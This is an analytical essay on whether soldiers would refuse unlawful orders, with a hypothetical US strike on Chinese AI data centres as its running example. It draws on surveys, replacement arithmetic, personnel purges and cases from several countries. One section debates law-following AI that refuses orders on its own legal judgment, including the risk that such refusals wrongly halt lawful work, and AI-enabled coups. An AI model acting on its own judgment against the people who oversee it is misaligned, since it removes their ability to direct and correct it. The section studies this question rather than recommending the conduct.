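The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty service members from 13 to 30 June 2025. The researchers report in The Conversation that 9 per cent said they would "obey any order", 9 per cent didn't know, and 2 per cent had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) describes the remaining 80 per cent as understanding their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law, even against orders.

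The researchers also asked the troops to describe an unlawful order in their own words. About a quarter wrote about a duty to disobey orders that were "obviously wrong", "obviously criminal" or the like, and 8 per cent mentioned immoral orders. Just over 40 per cent gave examples, most often harming civilians. More troops appealed to international law than to American law, and a few expected American law to get worse, including one who wrote that "the new laws will allow it".

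The troops were much less firm about specific orders. Only between a third and a half were willing to disobey orders to torture prisoners, to shoot civilians or deprive them of food, or to use a nuclear weapon against a city. Orders to shoot civilians or torture prisoners are about as plainly illegal as orders get. An order to bomb a data centre would look much more ordinary, so probably well under a third would refuse it.

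The answers also depended on the order of the questions. When the nuclear question came first, 69 per cent of troops said they would drop the bomb, compared with 56 per cent of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. If the two groups were about the same size, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. In another question, an explicit reminder that shooting civilians breaks international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

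A brief reminder from a lawyer or a commander might therefore change what some people do. But the researchers report no questions about lawful orders, so we can't tell whether a reminder would also make troops refuse orders they should obey. They also don't explain how they recruited the 818 respondents or how many were officers, which matters because a sergeant's answers are weak evidence of what a four-star admiral would do.

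### Why people may not do what they say

People are bad at predicting whether they would disobey. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. When Milgram described the experiment to 110 other people and asked how far they would go, all of them expected to stop before the end. In one standard version, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to the strongest shock.

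Milgram's variations are more useful than that famous result because some of them resemble parts of a military operation. When the volunteer only read out the questions and somebody else pressed the switch, 37 out of 40 continued to the end. Most people in an air campaign are in a similar position, since they fuel an aircraft or check coordinates and never release a bomb. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 out of 40 continued to the end. When two experimenters openly disagreed about whether to carry on, none of the volunteers continued.

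This last variation helps explain why it matters so much whether the executive branch takes a single position on an order's legality. A crew may well hesitate if it hears a judge advocate and a commander disagree, but it has much less reason to if it hears only that the Justice Department has approved the strike. However, Milgram's volunteers were civilians, and the psychologist Gina Perry later found in his archives that many had suspected the shocks weren't real, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

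In *Nature Communications*, Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2020) reported a more modern experiment with military participants. Participants could give another person a real, mildly painful shock for a little money, sometimes by their own choice and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. The researchers measured how far participants felt in control of their actions, partly by asking them to judge the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone, which tends to seem shorter to people who feel that they caused the tone.

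Life in a strict hierarchy seemed to make participants feel less responsible for their actions, even when they chose freely, but fully trained officers felt more responsible. That is mildly encouraging, because officers choose the targets. But the study measured how responsible people felt, and a person can feel fully responsible for an act and still do it.

The way people refuse also matters. Some of the troops in the Massachusetts survey said they would confront their superiors. Others imagined asking questions, creating diversions, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill". A pilot who pretends to be ill leaves the mission to another pilot, who never learns that anyone objected. The researchers cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases of troops disobeying illegal orders. She found that one person's disobedience makes it easier for others to disobey, and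 that refusals work best when people defend them openly.

### Three officers, or one officer and two replacements

Suppose each officer independently refuses a given order with probability one half. If three officers must all act and nobody can replace them, the order goes ahead only if all three agree. The chance of that is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, so the order fails seven times in eight. If the order needs only one officer, and the president can replace that officer twice, it fails only if all three people refuse. That happens one time in eight, even though each officer is just as likely to refuse as before.

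If *r* is the chance that each person refuses, the first arrangement blocks the order with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)³ and the second with probability *r*³. The table also includes a third arrangement, in which the people in three posts must all act but each has two possible replacements.

| Chance that each person refuses | Three officers, no replacements | One post, two replacements | Three posts, two replacements for each |
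|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% blocked | 0.1% blocked | 0.3% blocked |
| 50% | 87.5% blocked | 12.5% blocked | 33% blocked |
| 80% | 99% blocked | 51% blocked | 88% blocked |

An American strike most resembles the last column, except that a president has far more than two replacements available. A combatant commander, an air commander, a squadron commander and several crews all have to act, but each commander has a deputy and a wing has many crews. If each of the three posts had five possible replacements and every individual were 50 per cent likely to refuse, the order would fail only about 5 per cent of the time. A president can also bypass a whole command by giving the job to another.

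The armed forces design some systems this way. An American Minuteman missile squadron has five launch crews, and orders from any two of them are enough to launch all its missiles. Three crews could refuse without stopping the attack. If each crew independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the crews would block a launch only 19 per cent of the time. The Soviet submarine B-59 was closer to the first arrangement, because its crew couldn't fire its torpedo without Vasili Arkhipov's consent and nobody aboard could replace him.

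Militaries have a good reason to make officers replaceable. In the first arrangement, if each officer wrongly refused one lawful order in ten, together they would block 27 per cent of lawful orders, which no country would want in a war.

Refusal can still delay a strike on an AI project, however, because replacing people takes time. A deputy can take over a command within hours, but a new commander may want to read the plan, and a second refusal would probably reach the press. A three-day delay could stop the strike if the president's advisers have said that the Chinese model will be finished by Friday, but it won't if they have said next spring.

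### When officers think alike

The assumption that officers decide independently is false. They go to the same colleges, read the same target folder and hear about the same legal opinion. If their judgments matched perfectly, either all of them would refuse or none would, and both of the first two arrangements would block the order half the time. Shared judgment weakens the check when officers are irreplaceable, because the second and third officers add no further chance of a refusal, but it strengthens the check when a president can replace them, because the replacement for a dismissed objector would object too.

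A survey average can hide whether officers would split over each order or respond alike. "Half of officers would refuse" might mean that half would refuse any doubtful order, or that all would refuse the same half of the orders. The law makes the second pattern more likely. Almost all officers would refuse to shoot prisoners at a peaceful camp, but almost none would refuse a strike that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has approved and the target folder describes as an attack on a Chinese military facility. Officers would probably respond alike to most orders to bomb a data centre, and they would probably obey.

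A president who has just dismissed one admiral for refusing will also look for a replacement who is more likely to obey. If the first officer is 50 per cent likely to refuse, the second 25 per cent and the third 10 per cent, all three will refuse only 1.25 per cent of the time. Whitehead's research suggests that an open refusal could have the opposite effect, by showing the successor that a respected colleague thought the order was criminal. If this raised the second officer's chance of refusing to 70 per cent and the third's to 80 per cent, the order would fail 28 per cent of the time. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger, but choosing the successor gives the president a considerable advantage.

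### Dismissals and blocked promotions

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has used this power of choice more than any recent predecessor. By November 2025 he had fired or sidelined at least two dozen generals and admirals, according to The New York Times' *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation* (2025). By September 2026, only the heads of the Marine Corps and the Space Force remained from the Joint Chiefs he had inherited. Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026) also cites the Times's count of at least 45 officers he had personally removed from promotion lists that year.

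Hegseth knew some of the replacements well. When General James Mingus left early as the Army's vice chief of staff, Lieutenant General Christopher LaNeve, Hegseth's former senior military assistant, replaced him. Trump nominated LaNeve before Mingus had publicly announced he was leaving (Scribner 2026, *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth*).

The promotion lists also show what can happen when officials refuse Hegseth. In March 2026 he wanted to remove four Army officers, two Black and two female, from the list for promotion to one-star general. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and other Army leaders reportedly refused, so Hegseth removed the names himself (Air Force Times (2026)). It was unclear whether he had the authority to do so. Driscoll resigned at the end of August after months of clashes with Hegseth.

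That spring, nine Navy officers lost their promotions in the same way. Nevitt (2026), in *Can the Secretary of Defense Remove Admirals from a Promotion List?*, explains that a defense secretary has "enormous leeway" to remove officers from their posts but less power over promotion lists. Pentagon rules mention three grounds for removing an officer from a list: a procedural fault in the selection board, new adverse information, or a finding that the officer is no longer fit for promotion. The rules exclude adverse information more than ten years old, and one of the nine had reportedly served as a diversity liaison officer twenty years earlier.

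Nevitt thinks the nine would have a strong case if they sued, and that they could also ask a Navy records board to restore their names. The government could reply that the rules don't list every permissible ground for removing a name, and that promotions fall under the president's constitutional power of appointment. But even if all nine won, the ruling would protect only promotions, and Hegseth could still remove a commander from a post just before a strike.

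The Pentagon gives several reasons for the changes. Hegseth believes the armed forces lost sight of their core missions and that the officers who let this happen have to go, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth’s transformation of the Pentagon continues apace*. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the reports about the four Army officers "fake news" and said promotions go "to those who have earned them", as quoted in Bowman's *Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth blocks one-star promotions as Pentagon claims evidence of meritocracy* (2026) notes that four of the nine Navy officers were white men, so race and sex can't explain every case.

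A government also has a reasonable case for choosing its own generals. Kori Schake, who thinks officers must obey lawful orders or resign, told The New York Times that a new administration has the right to military leaders it trusts, but she worried that this administration was "squandering an enormous amount of talent".

### The 20 per cent cut

Hegseth is also cutting senior posts. A memorandum of May 2025, quoted in Axios' *Hegseth orders 20% cut to top military ranks* (2025), ordered cuts to "redundant force structure to optimize and streamline leadership". In September 2026 he doubled the planned cut in generals and admirals from 10 to 20 per cent, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. He described the change as "accountability and long overdue", according to ABC News' *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026). Some members of Congress called it a purge.

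The cut would remove about 170 generals and admirals and leave around 680 (Federal News Network, *Pentagon to cut 20% of general and admiral positions by Jan. 1*, 2026). It isn't certain how far the cut has progressed. Hegseth said in his September speech that roughly one in five had already gone, through dismissals or cuts to posts (CBS News, *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department*). On 1 December, neither his office nor the armed services would say whether they were meeting the target (Myers, *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*, 2026).

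The cut barely changes the replacement calculation, because 680 is still a very large pool of possible replacements. But it could matter indirectly. Having fewer senior officers on the staffs leaves fewer people who might read a plan and question it. Those who remain will compete for fewer posts, so anyone who wants one has a stronger reason to avoid annoying the secretary.

### Was objecting the reason?

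Reporters have linked some of the departures to what officers said about military operations. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse lost his post as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after the agency doubted Trump's claim that American bombing in June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The New York Times counts Kruse and Admiral Alvin Holsey, who questioned the boat strikes, among leaders ousted for candid assessments.

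Lieutenant General Joseph McGee, the Joint Staff's director of strategy and plans, left in October 2025. He had reportedly "pushed back" against Hegseth and General Dan Caine on Russia, Ukraine and the strikes in the Caribbean. But Task & Purpose, which relays the story from CNN, adds that people in Hegseth's office distrusted McGee's ties to General Mark Milley and to the previous defense secretary, Lloyd Austin.

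Hegseth fired McGee's successor, Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, in October 2026, after about a year in the post. *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) cites an anonymous source who spoke of a lack of confidence, while *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026) reports that officials accused him of leaking. Neither McGee nor Sylvia commanded forces, and nobody reports that either refused an order. But the director of plans is one of the officers most likely to see a plan to strike Chinese data centres while it is still a draft, and Hegseth has now removed two officers from that post.

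In other cases, the claim that an officer objected is a guess. The Pentagon gave no reason for removing General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, nearly five weeks into the Iran war (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the generals removed that day had likely been telling Hegseth that his war plans were "unworkable, disastrous, and deadly" (quoted in Common Dreams). One of those generals was the Army's chief chaplain, who would not normally advise on war plans, so Murphy's explanation can't be the whole one.

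Many of the reported reasons for Hegseth's actions against officers have nothing to do with orders. He blocked a promotion for Lieutenant General Douglas Sims because Sims seemed too close to Milley, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. He fired Rear Admiral Milton Sands, the commander of the Navy SEALs, who had pushed for female instructors in SEAL training. He withdrew Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly's nomination to lead the 7th Fleet after a right-wing website revived a story about a drag performance on Donnelly's ship.

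In August 2026, three regional commanders and the Navy chief formally disagreed with Hegseth about keeping forces in the Middle East. Their case is the best evidence that objectors are not routinely punished. Parnell called such objections "standard", and none of the four appears on Cook's list of high-profile departures, published at the end of October. Two months is a short time, and these officers carried out the deployment they had objected to. Still, their case suggests that a four-star officer can object in writing and keep the job, at least for a while.

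So the public evidence doesn't show that Hegseth systematically removes people who object. But the dismissals could still make officers less willing to refuse, because he explains so few of them. Officers who have to guess why colleagues lost their posts may decide not to question anything, including a target, even if the dismissals were only over diversity programmes. The New York Times interviewed 20 current and former officials, who described anxiety and mistrust among senior officers.

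A modest drop in officers' willingness to refuse would have a large effect. If each officer's chance of refusing fell from 50 to 30 per cent, three irreplaceable officers, any one of whom could stop an order, would still block it 66 per cent of the time, down from 87.5. But a single officer with two possible replacements would block it less than 3 per cent of the time, down from 12.5, because all three would have to refuse. Where officers are easy to replace, refusal works only if nearly everyone is willing, so intimidating even some of them removes most of the protection.

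### AI reduces the number of people who can refuse

Software can take over work from people who might have refused to do it. If a program that never refuses did the work of two of the three irreplaceable officers, the chance of blocking the order would fall from 87.5 to 50 per cent. The armed forces have automated parts of this work for years, for example by using cruise missiles instead of sending bomber crews over the target.

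In the Iran war of 2026, this extended to the choice of targets. According to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*, the United States credits its AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Older forms of AI had helped identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, but in Iran the armed forces also used large language models to identify and rank targets.

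People still approve the attacks, and American policy still calls for human involvement when AI systems help to kill, but it is less clear whether these people can realistically object. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) estimates how many reviewers would be needed if the systems recommended only 500 targets in 24 hours, half the reported number. At 15 to 30 minutes per target, the reviews would take 125 to 250 hours, or 16 to 32 people across three eight-hour shifts, not counting lawyers, commanders or anyone who checks the first reviewer. Reviewing the full 1,000 targets would take 32 to 63 people.

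Buzatu notes that public reports describe no review on that scale, though this doesn't prove there was none. Her figures also suggest that the United States could staff a proper review if its leaders wanted one, since sixty-three reviewers is a small number for an army that can strike a thousand targets. But Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says the centre helped build AI tools that cut the time needed to check information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Faster checks could give reviewers more time to think about doubtful targets, or they could let commanders approve more targets with fewer reviewers.

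Speed makes refusal harder, even for a reviewer who is formally free to refuse, because finding a reason to refuse takes time. Some Israeli soldiers in Gaza reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. That is too little time to learn that a building's owner has changed.

A strike on a Chinese AI project would involve perhaps a dozen buildings, and planners would probably have weeks to study them, so it needn't be rushed in this way. Autonomous weapons are the greater danger. Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous and robotic systems in September 2026. If such systems could reach a data centre without a crew, a president would need only the people who choose and approve the target and a small team to launch the weapons. With fewer people involved, each person's refusal matters more if nobody can replace them. But a small team is also easier to select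 for loyalty and to keep secret from anyone who might object.

### Should the AI refuse?

Some scholars want to build the lost safeguard into the software. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve their users only within the law, and refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law no matter who gives the order. Their proposal would impose legal duties directly on AI agents, which current law doesn't do. They think this has become practical because language models can read ordinary legal texts, so nobody has to translate statutes into computer code first.

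Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar similarly argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems could do the work of people who would have refused. They therefore want governments and companies to build military AI that won't help with a coup.

Copies of the same AI model tend to make the same judgment, so if a law-following AI refused an order, a president couldn't get around the refusal by asking another copy. That makes the AI much harder to replace than a squadron commander. But retraining the model or buying a different one would affect every copy at once, so a government that wanted obedience would only have to corrupt or replace one system, rather than dismiss two dozen generals in public.

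The companies that supply the AI models could also refuse. Shoker and Dorsey describe a contract dispute in February 2026 between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic, which grew into a confrontation over who sets the limits on AI in war. They argue that companies' "red lines" mostly rule out extreme uses, such as weapons with no human involvement, and don't cover the targeting tools that armed forces already use. A supplier that refuses can also be replaced, because the Pentagon buys from several AI companies and needs only one of them to agree.

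The harder problem is deciding what the AI should treat as law. Suppose OLC has approved a strike on a commercial AI cluster in peacetime. An AI that accepted the opinion would help carry out the strike, as most officers would, while one that rejected it would be putting its own legal judgment, or its developer's, above the government's. Officers who do that at least answer to a court-martial. The AI might also mistakenly judge a whole class of lawful strikes to be illegal, and every system running the same model might then stop working in the middle of a war. An enemy might try to cause this by making military sites look like hospitals to the software.

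A law-following AI would also know only what its users told it. If the target folder falsely listed a building as used by the Chinese army, the AI would have no more reason than the crew to refuse.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The AI could let people decide whether a strike is lawful, and refuse to process any target whose folder lacked a recent confirmation of who uses the building. Before the Minab school strike, officials reportedly ignored the targeting software's alerts about old intelligence. If the software had instead blocked the target, a named officer would have had to check the file against a recent satellite image, or accept responsibility for skipping the check, to unblock it.

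## Do officers in other countries have the same duty?

Most of the countries that might attack a rival's AI infrastructure have some rule against carrying out criminal orders, though China's is the weakest. Officers in several countries have refused or quietly failed to act against their own citizens, but very few are known to have refused to strike another country.

### The law in six countries

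| Country | What the law lets an officer refuse |
|---|---|
| Germany | Officers must refuse an order to commit a crime. They may refuse one that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. |
| Israel | Officers must refuse a patently unlawful order. |
| United Kingdom | Disobedience is an offence only if the command was lawful. |
| South Korea | The law on military service requires obedience, but the criminal law punishes disobedience only of legitimate orders. |
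| Russia | Disobeying an order known to be unlawful is no crime, and carrying one out can be. |
| China | No explicit right to refuse. Officers may object, but must obey unless the superior changes the order. |

Germany's rules are the most generous to soldiers. Its Soldiers Act lets superiors give orders only for official purposes and within domestic and international law. *Controversies in Military Ethics & Security Policy* (2019) traces these limits to the crimes that German soldiers committed on orders under the Nazis. Under Section 11 of the act, a soldier who refuses an order in the mistaken belief that it violates human dignity can escape punishment if the mistake was unavoidable and a formal complaint wasn't a reasonable option. An American officer who sincerely misjudges an order has no such defence.

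Israel's rule on unlawful orders comes from a massacre. On 29 October 1956, as the Suez war began, the border police imposed an early curfew on Arab villages inside Israel. Many villagers were out at work and didn't know about it. At Kafr Qasim the police shot dead nearly fifty of them, including women and children, as they came home. Most officers in neighbouring villages, who had the same orders, did not shoot.

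An Israeli military court convicted eight men in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that soldiers must refuse a patently unlawful order, which he described as having something like a black flag flying above it. He excluded orders whose illegality only a lawyer could discover. The standard was strict, but the punishment was light, and the convicted men were all free by 1960. Lieutenant Calley's case in the United States followed much the same pattern. Few orders to bomb a data centre would be patently unlawful in Halevy's sense.

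### Objecting to the war in Iraq

The 2003 invasion of Iraq tested whether British and German officers could object to a whole war, and the German officer won his case. Major Florian Pfaff refused to continue working on a software project for the armed forces because he couldn't rule out that it would help Germany support the invasion, according to the Bundesregierung's *Leitfaden der Bundeswehr zum Umgang mit Gewissensentscheidungen* (2006), a government answer to parliament. Humanistische Union's *Ein Fall von Zivilcourage*, a sympathetic account from a civil liberties group, reports that he underwent a week of psychiatric tests, which found nothing wrong. His superiors then failed to get him dismissed, and a military court ordered a demotion that never took effect.

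In June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted Pfaff of disobedience. The case report *Germany v. N* explains that the judges found serious doubts about the legality of the Iraq War and about Germany's part in it, but didn't rule that the war was illegal. Schultz, in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?*, thinks this was the first court opinion on the war's legality. The judges held that a soldier's constitutional freedom of conscience "cannot be superseded by an order", as quoted in DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005). They expected the armed forces to find such a soldier other work.

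The defence ministry read the ruling narrowly. According to Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich*, the ministry's guidance put missions that politicians had decided on ahead of conscience, because professional soldiers accept that risk when they join. Pfaff's case was also easy, because he worked in an office and a colleague could take over his work. A court might be much less sympathetic to a pilot who turned back on the way to a target. The ruling could still matter in an attack on an AI project. An American strike might depend on an ally's intelligence, software or communications, and a German officer asked to provide them could cite the Pfaff ruling.

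A British officer with a similar objection went to prison on an eight-month sentence. Malcolm Kendall-Smith, a Royal Air Force doctor, refused in 2005 to return to Iraq because he thought the British presence there was illegal. The judge at his court-martial ruled that United Nations resolutions had authorised the presence by then, and that someone of his rank couldn't be guilty of aggression anyway.

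Before the invasion, Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of the British armed forces, wanted a plain written statement that it was lawful, partly because Britain had joined the International Criminal Court and he feared that his troops might face trial there. Attorney General Peter Goldsmith had given Prime Minister Tony Blair a long and cautious opinion on 7 March 2003, but Boyce hadn't seen it. Goldsmith thought a further Security Council resolution would be the safest course. He saw a "reasonable case" for going ahead without one, but wasn't confident that a court would agree.

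Within a week Goldsmith had concluded that the better view was that the war was lawful. His office then confirmed in writing that the operation would comply with national and international law. This was the assurance Boyce had asked for, and the invasion went ahead.

Goldsmith later told the Iraq Inquiry that the armed forces deserved a clear answer, so Boyce's demand probably helped turn a doubtful opinion into a firm one, even though the Security Council had passed no new resolution. A commander who asks for a yes or no is likely to get a yes from a government that has already decided to attack. Boyce would have learned more by asking to read the full opinion, which set out the doubts.

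### South Korea's night of martial law

The best recent record of officers declining orders comes from South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to end martial law by a vote. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes what several officers did that night. The troops' helicopters needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for, which delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring the lawmakers out of the building, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Enough lawmakers got in to hold the vote, and they voted to lift martial law at 01:02.

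Military lawyers obstructed other parts of the plan. Colonel Yoon Bi-na, the legal director of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, and all six of her colleagues objected to seizing the election commission's servers. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young told the Army's 1st Corps that its orders were illegal because the declaration of martial law was unconstitutional. The corps sent no troops, although other units did.

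The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. The judges wrote that parliament could vote in time only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police" (translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). "Passive" fairly describes much of what happened, since Cho and others stalled on their orders without openly refusing them. Colonel Kim was in a stronger position. His job gave him the authority to say no, as Vasili Arkhipov's had aboard the Soviet submarine, so he only had to ask a routine question and wait for a proper answer.

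The commanders above them mostly went along with Yoon. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five of them to between nine and 18 years in prison for sending troops to parliament and the election commission and organising teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The longest term went to Yeo In-hyung, the counterintelligence commander. The court found that he knew from meetings with Yoon and the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, that the plan's purpose was illegal. All three men had attended the same high school. Yoon was sentenced to life in prison in February for leading an insurrection (JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison* (2026)), and has appealed.

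A president who is planning something illegal can choose which senior officers to tell, which weakens the argument that senior officers will be the main check because they know the most. In Seoul, the colonels Yoon hadn't chosen caused him more trouble than the senior officers he had.

The colonels also had advantages that a bomber crew wouldn't have. They could see that their target was their own parliament and that crowds were gathering outside it. Within three hours, lawmakers had given an authoritative answer on whether martial law should continue. No institution would give a crew attacking a Chinese data centre such an answer before the missiles landed.

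South Korea has since tried to give soldiers a legal right to refuse unlawful orders. Article 25 of its law on military service requires soldiers to obey superiors' official orders. In September 2025, Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back and nine other lawmakers introduced a bill to let them refuse unlawful ones, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*. The ministry proposed letting soldiers refuse "clearly illegal" orders without harm to their careers. In January 2026, an advisory committee added that the law should protect them from insubordination charges and help them recognise an unlawful order, The Asia Business Daily reports.

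Yoo Yong-won, an opposition lawmaker and former defence journalist, objected that a one-second delay in battle can be fatal and that orders depend on immediate obedience (The Asia Business Daily, *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine*). This is a strong objection for a gunner under fire, but a weak one for colonels who have hours to think. The ministry partly accommodated the critics in February by suggesting that soldiers could first raise an objection. *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (Hwang, 2026) reports that in June the ministry was still considering a system in which somebody would assess an order's legality before a soldier could refuse it. Article 25 hadn't changed by then.

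Such a procedure would suit a planned strike, where planners could ask for a ruling weeks ahead, better than a night like 3 December, when a colonel would have to wait for a ruling while helicopters circled.

### General Xu and the army of the party

China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party, whose Central Military Commission commands them. People's Liberation Army regulations let officers suggest changes to an order but require them to carry it out if their superior insists. Disobeying orders in wartime can bring the death penalty if it causes heavy losses. Chinese law makes it a crime to kill innocent civilians in a war zone, so a soldier could in theory face trial for obeying an order to do so, but the law doesn't clearly protect a soldier who refuses.

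Major General Xu Qinxian refused anyway in May 1989, when he commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the best units near Beijing, where students had occupied Tiananmen Square. A six-hour video of his secret court-martial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). The video shows in detail what he did and why.

Xu was in hospital with kidney stones when his superiors summoned him on 18 May. They told him to bring 15,000 armed troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing within two days. In Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), a transcript of the trial, he recalls replying that this was a mass political movement that needed a political solution, and that the police should be enough if force was necessary. He wanted the party's and government's top bodies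 to discuss the matter, perhaps with the national legislature, and warned that whoever carried out such a task might become a "sinner of history".

Xu's superiors demanded that he at least pass the order on. He telephoned it to Wang Fuyi, the army's political commissar, and said he wouldn't command the operation himself. A commissar represents the party in a Chinese unit and shares authority with its commander, so Wang could take Xu's place. The 38th Army went in without Xu, and on the night of 3 June its troops killed many civilians as they fought their way to the square.

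At the trial, prosecutors accused Xu of saying that the state, not the party, should issue such orders. That claim challenges the basis of military authority in China, and Xu denied making it. He also argued that prosecutors were applying a wartime offence to a situation very different from war, because in war "the battle lines are clear". The court sentenced him to five years in prison. The 1997 criminal code later closed this gap by treating martial-law duty as wartime.

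Xu testified that he objected to sending soldiers into a crowd where good and bad people were mixed together, and he contrasted this with ordinary combat. Nothing in his testimony suggests that he would have refused to fire missiles at a foreign country. He also insisted that his unit should obey even though he wouldn't take part.

Xi Jinping has removed many of China's most senior generals since 2023, officially for corruption in most cases. Their successors are probably even less willing to refuse orders than officers were in 1989. But outsiders should be cautious about predicting this, since the record of the most famous refusal in the PLA's history stayed secret for 35 years.

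### Russian law and Russian practice

Russian law looks similar to Western law. Article 42 of the criminal code holds soldiers responsible for deliberate crimes they commit on orders they know to be unlawful, and protects those who disobey such orders. In September 2022, seven months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia also set a penalty of two to three years in prison for refusing to fight. A soldier who relied on Article 42 would have to persuade a Russian court that the order was plainly criminal, while the government is punishing people for criticising the war.

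As in China, the best-known refusals involved orders to use force inside the country. In 1962 General Matvei Shaposhnikov refused to use tanks against striking workers in Novocherkassk. Other troops opened fire and killed more than twenty people, and Shaposhnikov later lost his post and his party membership. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit held back from storming the Russian parliament, and several commanders sided with Russian President Boris Yeltsin. The coup collapsed within three days. In December 1994 General Eduard Vorobyov declined to lead the assault on Chechnya, a breakaway region of Russia, because he thought the troops weren't ready. Someone else took command, and the first attack on Grozny, the Chechen capital, was a disaster.

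The Alpha unit succeeded, unlike Shaposhnikov and Vorobyov, because many others held back at the same time and soldiers had a rival leader to follow. Officers ordered to strike another country would rarely have either advantage.

### Orders to attack abroad

South Korea offers an unusually direct comparison because President Yoon gave both kinds of order within a few months. Before he declared martial law, he had drones flown over Pyongyang, North Korea's capital. Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026) reports that the trial court found he and Kim Yong-hyun hoped to provoke North Korea into an attack that would justify martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut both men's sentences in that case from 30 years to 23. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) quotes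 the appeal court as calling the plan "highly reprehensible".

The drone flights went ahead. *From Pyongyang drone flights to Marine's death* (Lee, 2025) describes testimony that Yoon bypassed the normal chain of command and gave the order directly to Major General Kim Yong-dae, the head of the drone command. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul newspaper, reports further testimony that Kim let only lieutenant colonels and above attend briefings. If that is right, the junior officers had little chance to object, because they didn't know what the flights were for. Kim received a suspended sentence.

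One reported refusal in Seoul concerned a strike abroad. About a week before martial law, Kim Yong-hyun supposedly ordered an attack on the sites where North Korea was launching balloons full of rubbish, and Admiral Kim Myung-soo, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed it. An opposition lawmaker reported this, citing a tip from a senior officer. According to The Asia Business Daily, the Joint Chiefs replied that nobody had given such an order, so the chairman couldn't have refused it. Public evidence doesn't establish which account is correct.

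The clearest case of aircrew openly refusing orders is from Israel. In July 2002 its air force dropped a one-tonne bomb on a house in Gaza, killing a Hamas commander and more than a dozen other people, many of them children. In September 2003, 27 pilots signed a public letter refusing to carry out air strikes on populated areas of the occupied territories, which they called illegal and immoral. The air force grounded those who were still flying, and the strikes continued. Israel's Supreme Court had already ruled in 2002 that reservists couldn't refuse particular missions on grounds of conscience.

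An Israeli dispute from 2010 comes closest to the case of an AI project, because it concerned a preventive strike on a rival's technology. In 2012, the Israeli television programme *Uvda* reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defence Minister Ehud Barak had told the armed forces to prepare for an imminent attack on Iran's nuclear sites. Lieutenant General Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, and Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad intelligence agency, objected. Dagan said the two ministers might be going to war illegally, without the cabinet decision they needed. But according to Barak, Ashkenazi had said the armed forces weren't ready. Israel didn't attack in 2010, but it bombed the sites in June 2025.

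If Barak's account is right, a general may have stopped a strike by answering no to "can we do this?" Dagan objected that the wrong people had made the decision. He didn't claim that bombing Iran would break international law, which would have been much harder to check.

Soviet and Russian officers have had less success. In 1979 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, argued against invading Afghanistan. The party's leaders told him to leave policy to them, and he helped carry out the invasion. In February 2022 Captain Farid Chitav and 11 members of his National Guard unit refused to enter Ukraine, pointing out that they had no passports and that their duties were inside Russia. They lost their jobs. No senior Russian officer is publicly known to have refused to take part in the invasion of Ukraine.

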